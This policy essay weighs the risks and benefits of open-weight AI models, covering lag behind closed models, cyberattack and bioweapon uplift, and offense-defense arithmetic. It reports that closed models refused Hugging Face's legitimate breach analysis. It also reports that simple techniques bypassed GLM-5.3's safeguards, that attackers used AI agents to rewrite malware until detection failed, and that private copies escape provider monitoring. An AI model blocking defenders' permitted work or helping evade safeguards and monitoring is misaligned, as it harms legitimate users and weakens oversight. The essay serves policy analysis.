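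A state with its own chips could train a model as well as run one, but the largest models would take it years. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. If each of the state's 3,125 chips performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training keeps it busy 40% of the time, the chips would finish that training in about 54 days, during which they could do nothing else. Epoch's estimates for American models are much less certain. At 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, GPT-5 would take the state about 20 months. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would take nearly 13 years at 5 × 10²⁶. The laboratory in the table could train Grok 4 in about 46 days.

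Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index, half a year after Grok 4 came out and with about an eighty-sixth of the computing. Developers who follow can use better methods than the leader had, and may train on the leading model's answers. This helps states that want to catch up, because a given level of ability takes less computing to reach over time, but leading still takes far more.

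A state that downloaded K2.5 would still have to do most of that work, because a new generation takes a new training run, a large dataset and an experienced team. The 54 days also leave out the computing used in experiments before the final run. The cost of running a model falls much faster. Gomes cites a 280-fold drop between November 2022 and October 2024 for a model as good as GPT-3.5. At that rate the citizen group could afford to run something like K3 before long, but by then the laboratories would be using better models.

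### Who keeps publishing?

People who have a model's weights but can't train a successor depend on the few companies that publish one. The research firm RedMonk found that Chinese companies made nearly all of the largest and best open-weight models in 2026, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports. It named Nemotron, from Nvidia, and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, among the few exceptions. Amazon has since released another, Ergo.

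RedMonk also cited figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Chinese models' share of the tokens that businesses used there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. These figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market because they leave out businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Open models collect only about 4% of AI revenue, although 79% of developers build with them, according to Krikorian. Z.ai earned $105 million in all of 2025, according to CAISI, while *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion by August 2026. These two revenue figures cover different periods, but they differ several hundredfold, which matters because revenue pays for the next training run.

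Companies that publish open weights have reasons to stop. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, pointed out in 2025 that open-weight models cost a great deal to develop and often have no clear business model. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of their successor, Muse Spark. Alibaba sells Qwen 4 only as a service, and it restricts commercial use of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model while publishing a much smaller one under a permissive license. Moonshot tightened its license terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The American companies that do publish are no more dependable. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* complains that their releases are voluntary one-offs that developers can't plan around, and that the leading laboratories don't publish even their older models.

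Governments can also interrupt the supply. According to RedMonk, China backs Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai partly through a state fund of about $8 billion, so a change of policy in Beijing could affect all four at once. Washington can restrict access to chips. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and that Zhipu (Z.ai) had reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. American laboratories were also making distillation harder. Tom's Hardware estimated that the lag could grow to nine months.

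The copies already in circulation would survive all of this, but they would become outdated. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and, with no new release, 93 days behind by December 3.

### Models that only their developers use

The table gives the lag between open-weight models and closed models that people outside the laboratory could use or test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a laboratory works with a model for three months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it six months after it goes on sale, the real lag is nine months.

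In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of selling it to everyone. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues, who think GLM-5.3 brought comparable abilities to the public about five months later. Anthropic restricted access for security reasons, and the defenders wanted to fix the vulnerabilities. A company or government with worse intentions could have exploited such vulnerabilities during those months. Open-weight developers also hold back some abilities. For example, Moonshot's unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than the version it published.

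A laboratory can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) describes a letter, organized by employees of leading AI companies and signed by more than 1,300 people, warning that these companies may be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, the months before a model's release could be the most valuable, and outsiders would get none of the benefit. Scott expects two tiers to form. Adaptable models would spread throughout the economy, while a small group of companies would build the most advanced systems and help write the rules for them.

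### When is a lag of months decisive?

CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview suggests that how much power open weights spread depends on the task. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On a high school mathematics competition they scored 98.6% and 99.5%. The gap was much wider on two tests with long tasks that the model has to carry out by itself. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1% at rewriting programs in a different programming language, and they scored 21.4% and 57.2% on the Chrome attacks.

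A lag matters little when the weaker model is good enough for the task. A newspaper that wants to trace payments through a ministry's accounts, or a court that needs a summary of 10,000 pages, gets nearly the same help from either model. The lag matters most in a direct contest, especially one that a single win can settle. A group that breaks into an army's command system doesn't have to win again six months later, when the defenders have a better model.

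Open models also offer less protection against a fast power grab. Opponents of a leader who spends five years weakening the courts can keep adopting better models, though always a few months behind the leader's, while opponents of a group that seizes power in a weekend have only the models they already hold. If AI research sped up as in Davidson's scenario, with three years of progress in four months, even the 64-day gap between K3.1 Pro and its closed equal would amount to about a year and a half of ordinary progress.

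Supporters of the hedge can answer that opponents can make a takeover harder without matching the would-be ruler's AI. Suppose a group must defeat ten institutions, such as the courts, the broadcasters and the electoral commission, and has a 90% chance against each if they have no AI of their own. It beats all ten about 35% of the time. If the institutions have weaker models that cut the group's chance against each to 50%, it beats all ten about once in a thousand attempts, and knowing this may deter it from trying.

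A weaker model that its owner controls can also be more useful than a stronger one that refuses to help. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, the company first turned to closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then used one of Zhipu's open-weight GLM models in its defense, according to @IT.

The arithmetic holds only if the group must win all ten contests and the contests are separate. If it needs to win only one, such as control of the army, the weaker models cut its chances from 90% to 50%, which may not deter anyone. The contests may also be linked, because ten institutions that rely on the same published model share its weaknesses, and the group can download that model and practice against it beforehand.

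## What does open release add to misuse?

Thieves and terrorists can download open weights as easily as the courts and newspapers that use them to keep up with a government. How much the weights add to misuse depends on who the attacker is and what they could do without them. For example, a model that is no help to an intelligence service may greatly help a beginner. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that people who test models for misuse often leave the attacker vague. Zhang recommends that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, equipment, money and time before testing begins.

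Capable states and organized criminals already employ skilled people. A model saves them labor, and a private copy lets them use it unobserved. Small-scale opportunists have little skill or money, so they gain most from a cheap tool that does the difficult part for them. There are very few would-be mass killers, and most don't know how to make a weapon that could kill thousands. If a model could make up for their lack of training, one successful attack could do more harm than many years of ordinary crime.

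### What can a published model do for a hacker?

The best evidence comes from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026 after a two-week delay for safety testing. Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training. Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Its scores more than doubled on tests of exploitation, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack. The growth can't have been a complete surprise, because Z.ai had deliberately let the model practice finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

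Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April. In ExploitBench, a model has to build a complete attack on a known Chrome flaw. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second test, which Anthropic runs internally, a model has to take full control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview.

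Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at none of those 100 tasks. This is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 2% would score zero about 13% of the time. But Kimi K3 also scored zero in Anthropic's tests, as it had when the British and American governments tested it on the Chrome flaws in July. Before GLM-5.3, there was probably no downloadable model that could write complete attacks of this kind.

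The researchers also worked with the model to look for unreported flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. It found others in wireless and graphics drivers.

Anthropic sells closed models, and a finding that open ones are dangerous helps its business. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and calling for regulation. Z.ai also has a commercial reason to advertise GLM-5.3's skill, so the agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence than it might seem.

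Testers who sell no AI models reached similar conclusions. CAISI's September assessment, which ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking, put it about four months behind the leading American systems, as The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports. On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, rated the model's skill at building attacks at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

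The security research firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a complete attack made up of many dependent steps. The model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. The strongest closed models did much better, though they were tested on different sets of scenarios.

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building complete attacks on known Chrome flaws | Fasano and colleagues | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 (14%) |
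| Taking full control of a program | Fasano and colleagues | 4% of tasks | Mythos Preview, 6%; GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, none |
| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 in a separate test |
| Finding known vulnerabilities | Z.ai | 84.5% | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower |

The last row deserves the least weight. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that Irregular ran a separate test of how well GLM-5.3 finds vulnerabilities in open-source code, and that code the model recalled from its training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model may already have known some of the answers. Recall from training can't fully explain the results of Anthropic's sessions, where the flaws were new.

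Anyone who holds a model's published weights can remove its safeguards cheaply, but attackers may not need to. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against safeguarded Claude models.

### What would states and organized criminals gain?

Closed models already help serious attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in which attackers used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used Claude at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected one of the group's hacking tools, AI agents rewrote the tool until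 the software no longer detected it.

Anthropic also found criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also extracted data belonging to about 200 customers from another company's systems, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. None of these operations used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

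Attackers did not need open weights for any of this, but they had to send their requests to a company that could read them. Anthropic disrupted each operation, used what it learned to improve its safeguards and passed information to the authorities. It could describe the Russian group's targets, tools and working habits in detail, and it knew one operator's online nickname. If the group had run GLM-5.3 on its own computers, no developer could have learned any of that from its requests.

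This protection is incomplete. Anthropic disrupted the Russian group only after the group had taken a great deal of data, and the criminals used one stolen AI access key for about three weeks. But even weak monitoring is likely to catch an attacker who needs many attempts. Suppose a provider notices one malicious attempt in five, and an attack takes ten attempts. The attacker has about an 11% chance of going unnoticed, while someone with a private copy of the model can make a thousand attempts without the developer noticing any of them.

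Running a downloaded model also has drawbacks for an attacker. The best open-weight model is months behind the best closed one, and a large model needs expensive computers. This may be why a capable espionage group accepted the risk of using Claude, though other explanations are possible, such as confidence that nobody would catch it. A group that has just lost its accounts has a stronger reason to switch to a downloaded model.

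Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that organized crime and quasi-state hackers depend on many people doing different jobs, such as breaking in, staying hidden and moving through a network. They aren't short of any single skill, but a private AI agent could help with most of these jobs. Anthropic's investigators agree that the danger extends to the whole operation, not only to writing exploits. If they are right, the tests in the table miss much of what such groups would gain. A model that can't write an attack on Chrome may still be able to draft convincing emails in Ukrainian or search a million stolen documents for a password.

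The clearest real case on the open side may not have involved downloaded weights. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that lets a model take actions on a computer, and an open-source agent can send its requests to a closed model as easily as to an open one. Axios doesn't name the model behind this attack. The case does confirm that attackers use freely available software to automate their work, which Anthropic also found among the groups it investigated.

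Counting recorded cases would also mislead, because they would lean toward closed models even if attackers used open and closed models equally. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that evidence of AI in real cyberattacks was growing, relying on security analyses by AI companies, which can search their customers' requests. Nobody can do this for copies of open models running on private computers. Investigators have to work from what an attacker left on the victim's machines, and that may not reveal which model wrote it.

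### What would small-scale opportunists gain?

Opportunistic attackers search the internet for anyone who has left a weakness open, and they are limited by the cost and skill each attempt requires. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 rivaled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working independently and cost about half as much to run.

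Fasano and colleagues gave GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of the model, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome vulnerability and another known flaw. It combined the two into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, with 20 minutes of human attention. Someone with an exploit like this can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the update. But the 20 minutes came from professional security researchers, who knew what to ask for and could tell whether the model was on the right track. A beginner might need far longer or fail.

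Downloadable weights help opportunists less directly than they help states, because few opportunists could run the full GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware notes that a version without safeguards would need enormous computing power to work at a usable speed. Most opportunists would have to rent it, and the $20.40 is the price on Z.ai's own service, where the company could in principle watch its customers. Open release still helps them by giving them a choice of hosts. Someone banned by one host of GLM-5.3 can try another, and some hosts may not check at all, whereas someone banned by Anthropic can't buy Claude's newest model from a competitor. Cost will also probably become less of a barrier, since each level of ability gets cheaper to run over time.

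Opportunists also already misuse closed models. Anthropic reports that an activist hacker using stolen access keys and, separately, criminals seeking money each sustained attacks on several victims. It says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. For this group, open weights mostly add to an existing trend by making attacks cheaper and harder to interrupt.

### What would a would-be mass killer gain?

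Biological weapons are the main worry about misuse because a disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. Making a biological weapon, unlike hacking, takes hands-on laboratory skill as well as instructions. Growing cells, handling tiny volumes of liquid and noticing that a sample has gone wrong are skills people usually learn in person.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could replace that teacher. The study gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google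 and OpenAI, with the automatic filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The trial's main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% to finish with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the similar results are weak evidence that AI made no difference.

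Other results are weak evidence that AI helped. In cell culture, the task with the highest success rate, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps at 21 of the 22 points the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 28 would succeed with AI by this estimate, with an interval from 15 to 52.

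The chat records suggest that the models helped only a little because they often made mistakes in tasks involving genetic sequences, and beginners couldn't always spot them. The models did give usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

Before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find the worst the model could do if someone tampered with it. By Zhang's account, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which people could already download, did about as well, so the marginal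 risk on this test was small.

A model can score close to an expert on written questions, while beginners who consult models mostly fail in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues think that a trained person can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a beginner can't. If they are right, the people to worry about already have some biology training, and their trial provides little evidence about such people. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which real attackers would have to do and which might stop most of them.

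Neither study can show what the models of late 2026 would add. The trial used systems from mid-2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived in its last weeks. OpenAI's test measured an open model from August 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which anyone could download by June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so open models are probably now more capable than those the novices used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because newer tools built for biologists make fewer mistakes.

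More recent testing has mostly been inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. Zhang adds that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. A closed developer can refuse and monitor requests. Anthropic lists biological misuse among the activities it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which it could do only because the requests went through its own service. A published model of the same ability would raise the same uncertainty without that protection, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do.

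A modest uplift could still matter if the harm is large enough. If ten people try to start an epidemic over a decade, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. That rises to 13% if AI increases each person's chance as much as Hong and colleagues estimate for a typical task, and to 23% at the top of their interval. The starting numbers are invented, and a real attack differs from a laboratory exercise. The example also keeps the number of people at ten, though more might try if AI made success look possible.

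### Don't attackers have other tools already?

The usual objection is that withholding weights protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) observes that researchers can already find many of the bugs that models like Mythos find, without using those models. It cites a claim by the AI security company Aisle that its system beat Mythos in several tests. Aisle has a commercial interest in that claim, but the general point is sound. Attackers broke into computers long before language models existed, and Anthropic's record shows how much they can do with closed models.

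A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments focus on securing computer systems, to prepare for a world in which everybody has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk.

Whether attackers already have a substitute for an open model depends on who they are. A state can hire people who write exploits, so GLM-5.3 gives it little it couldn't already buy. Mythos Preview was equally skilled months earlier, but criminals couldn't use it as a substitute because Anthropic chose who had access. Claude Opus 4.6 was on general sale but couldn't do the harder task in Anthropic's tests. GLM-5.3 therefore gave ordinary attackers something new. This weakens Kapoor and colleagues' early 2024 judgment that open models added little risk in vulnerability search. That judgment rested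 partly on attackers already having comparable tools.

The objection also becomes stronger with every release, even if the world becomes no safer, because each released model, now including GLM-5.3, joins the baseline for judging the next. The small steps that Bengio and colleagues warn about can also make more victims profitable to attack. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 and each of five releases cuts that cost by 20%. No single release looks decisive, but after all five the attack costs about $328. A thief who could extract $400 from a victim would have lost money on the attack before the first release but would profit after the fifth.

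Accumulation is a stronger argument against a series of releases than against any one of them. A developer that withholds a model prevents only its own contribution, and a rival may release a comparable model a few months later. The argument also depends on defenders not adapting. If they use the same releases to make an attack more expensive, its cost may not fall to $328.

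## Does wide access help defenders or attackers more?

Defenders can download the same models as attackers. A hospital's security team can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in the hospital's computers, and so can a criminal. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things the balance between attack and defense could mean, such as how easy attacks are or how much damage they do, and questions whether a single verdict on AI's overall effect would be useful even within cybersecurity. The answer also varies between fields, because a software company can send a fix to every customer overnight, but a vaccine can't be distributed that quickly.

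### What happens when both sides get better tools?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when attackers and defenders both spend more, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* In their calculations, the added spending favors attackers when both sides spend little and favors defenders when both already spend a lot.

Their software example concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each unit of effort finds a new one at random. If the defender also finds a flaw, they will fix it and the attacker can't use it. If each side spends one unit, the attacker finds one flaw, and there is a 90% chance that the defender missed it. If each spends ten, both find all ten flaws and the attacker has none left to use.

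| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance the defender missed each one | Zero days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

If there are N flaws, and the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D) / N zero days, as long as neither A nor D exceeds N.

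Giving both sides more resources can similarly help the defender in an invasion. A small army has to leave gaps along its border, and the invader can concentrate its forces at one of them. The Maginot Line, France's chain of fortifications before the Second World War, did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany attacked there. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources, because an army that can hold its whole border in strength leaves no gap to attack. They expect this pattern only where defenders can eventually cover nearly every route of attack. They think it may hold for drone swarms but probably not for missile defense.

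Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better tool for finding flaws as extra effort for whoever has it. A new open-weight model would therefore add to the effort of both attackers and defenders. That helps attackers if both sides have put in little effort so far, and defenders if both have already put in a substantial amount. Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so nobody can say which case applies. The calculation also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding.

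The table assumes both sides make the same effort. If an attacker spends five units and a company spends nothing, the attacker keeps all five flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest. Publishing weights makes that investment cheaper, but a small clinic with no security staff may never run the model.

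Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other finds. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, because it already knows about more of the flaws the attacker finds. This could be an advantage of open weights, since defenders can run the same model as attackers. Lang (2026), who works for the software company Red Hat, argued in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion among security specialists, that different people who ask a language model similar questions will get similar results. He concluded that defenders should treat any flaw found this way as already public. This is one practitioner's judgment, but if he is right, a defender who finds a flaw first has little time to fix it.

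### When does publishing knowledge help attackers?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether publishing research causes more misuse than it prevents. For attackers, it matters whether they could get the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill and equipment to use it. The same factors matter for defenders, as do whether an effective defense exists, how many people would work on one, and what it would cost to put it in place everywhere.

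Publication makes the most difference to people who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A leading intelligence service may be too capable to gain much, and a complete beginner may not be capable enough. The zone depends on what a developer publishes. Weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model, so publishing them helps attackers and defenders whom a scientific paper would not have helped.

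Whether publishing a weakness helps defenders depends partly on how easily they can fix it. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send out the repair automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system, building by building. For nuclear weapons there is hardly any remedy to spread. A design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbor defend against one.

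Developers often defend a release by saying that somebody else would soon publish something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Asking this also addresses the problem of many small releases adding up. This rule is easier to follow in a field that can coordinate than among rival laboratories in different countries.

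They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples, without measurements. Their conclusion covers only misuse and leaves out other benefits of openness, such as more civilian control over science. Much of their worry came from AI that imitates people, whereas a model that finds software flaws works in the field they considered easiest to defend.

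### Can defenders fix software as fast as models find flaws?

Z.ai opened a public register of software flaws on August 14, 2026, the day it announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. The technology company noze examined the register four days later for its article *GLM-5.3* and counted 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects. Of these findings, 1,097 were critical or high in severity.

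Outside groups submitted many of the findings, including 1,364 from a company called Clouditera Security, a combined 537 from laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities, and 205 from another company, nsfocus. The register is therefore evidence that many defenders can use these models productively, but it doesn't show that they needed the weights, because Z.ai also offers its models as a service and had not yet published the weights of GLM-5.3.

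The register had disclosed only 53 of the findings by August 18. The other 2,383 were under embargo, which keeps the details secret while the software's maintainers prepare a fix. Noze does not report how many of the flaws have been fixed.

Anthropic (2026) counts fixes on its public list of flaws found by Claude, its closed model. Coopersmith (2026) recorded what the list showed in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

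| List | Date | Flaws | Projects | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 22, 2026 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 (6%) |
| Anthropic | November 2, 2026 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 (12%) |
| Z.ai | August 18, 2026 | 2,436 | 269 | No count; 53 disclosed |

Many of the flaws were recent additions to Anthropic's list in November, so the 12% understates how many maintainers will eventually fix. But even if all 629 fixes had gone to flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. Some of the rest may not need fixing, because Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an independent check and warns that they may include false alarms.

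This changes the result of Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation, which assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If defenders fix only one in eight and each side uses five units of effort, an attacker can expect 4.7 usable flaws instead of 2.5. If each side uses ten, the attacker can expect about nine instead of none. Under these assumptions, extra effort on both sides starts to favor defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find. Publishing a better flaw-finding model without also speeding up repairs could therefore help attackers at every level of effort in the table.

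Defenders are limited mainly by how many people can check and repair flaws. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them, confirming 94%. An earlier research project described by noze confirmed only nine new flaws from 759 program crashes, but its AI systems were older and a crash is weaker evidence than a finished report. Fewer false alarms make checking easier, but someone still has to write and test each repair. Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects, wrote in the same discussion as Lang that his teams' processes were "bursting at the seams". His projects allow at most 90 days of secrecy for each flaw. If other people can find the flaw with the same model, attackers may have most of those 90 days to use it.

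Publishing a fix doesn't end the danger either, because customers have to install it. Attackers can study the fix to learn where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit from public information in eight hours. If a program has a million users and 90% of them update within a week, an attacker who is ready on the first day can still target 100,000 people at the end of the week. Automatic updates shorten this delay for browsers and phones, but a factory or hospital that has to test each update before installing it will take longer.

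Open models make it cheaper to search for software flaws. FriendliAI, a company that rents out AI models, describes a test of a bug-hunting program that uses a language model. With GLM-5, an earlier open-weight model, the program found 35 flaws for $392, or about $11 each. With Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro it found 41, at $59 to $76 each if the run cost the $2,400 to $3,100 that FriendliAI gives for a closed model. Conventional random testing found eight flaws for $3,264. FriendliAI earns money by serving GLM-5, so it has a reason to publicize this comparison. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that tests by the companies Semgrep and Graphistry also suggested that GLM-5.2 was competitive on some defensive tasks.

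Low prices matter most to volunteers who maintain free software and can't afford a closed model. Knight (2026), in *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*, quotes Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the web company Vercel, who expected GLM-5.3's lower cost to be "a boon for defensive security work" after his engineers tested it. Attackers pay the same low price. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the same release by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Both statements are predictions, and OpenAI competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

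### Should a defender depend on a service that watches its users?

The best-documented case of a defender needing an open model is Hugging Face's investigation of its July 2026 breach. Closed models refused to analyze its records of the attack, which were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face complained that the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

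The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The model helped them reconstruct the order of events, work out which passwords and access keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, though much of the time saved may come from using AI at all, whether or not its weights are open. Keeping the work in-house also meant that no stolen credentials went to an outside company. SC Media reports that Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack.

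The case supports open weights, with some limits. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it was better prepared than most companies to run a large one. Its own monitoring had already detected the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 helped explain the attack rather than prevent it. A closed provider could also have solved the problem by recognizing the security team and lifting the block, but the credentials would then have left Hugging Face's systems.

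The safeguards that got in Hugging Face's way also help make closed services risky for criminals. Saxe argues that attackers who used closed models before June 2026 had to work in a "panopticon", a prison in which a guard can see every cell. Even if they got an account and tricked the model into helping, the company kept a record of their requests, from which investigators could later learn their methods, goals and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, because an attacker can run it on eight Nvidia H200 chips in a warehouse. Saxe expects criminals to set up a black market that rents out such models, so customers won't need their own hardware.

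He infers from attackers' limited use of AI agents that fear of exposure had been holding them back. Anthropic's reports that attackers used Claude for espionage and theft show that this fear did not deter everyone, and nobody can count the attackers who stayed away.

Saxe thinks it is too late for governments to keep AI away from attackers, and that defenders should get the best models quickly, even if some attackers then reach the closed ones too. He objected to the government's restriction of Mythos because it took a closely watched model away from defenders while attackers could download GLM-5.2. He says that defenders had been fixing flaws found by frontier models far faster than attackers were exploiting new ones, but gives no figures. Anthropic's count from May is compatible with that claim, though 94% of the reported flaws had no known fix.

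He distinguishes wide access from open weights. A closed service can give thousands of defenders access and still record what each of them does. Downloaded weights are more useful to defenders whom the service would block or who can't share their data with it, but they give attackers the same privacy.

### Would biology follow the same pattern?

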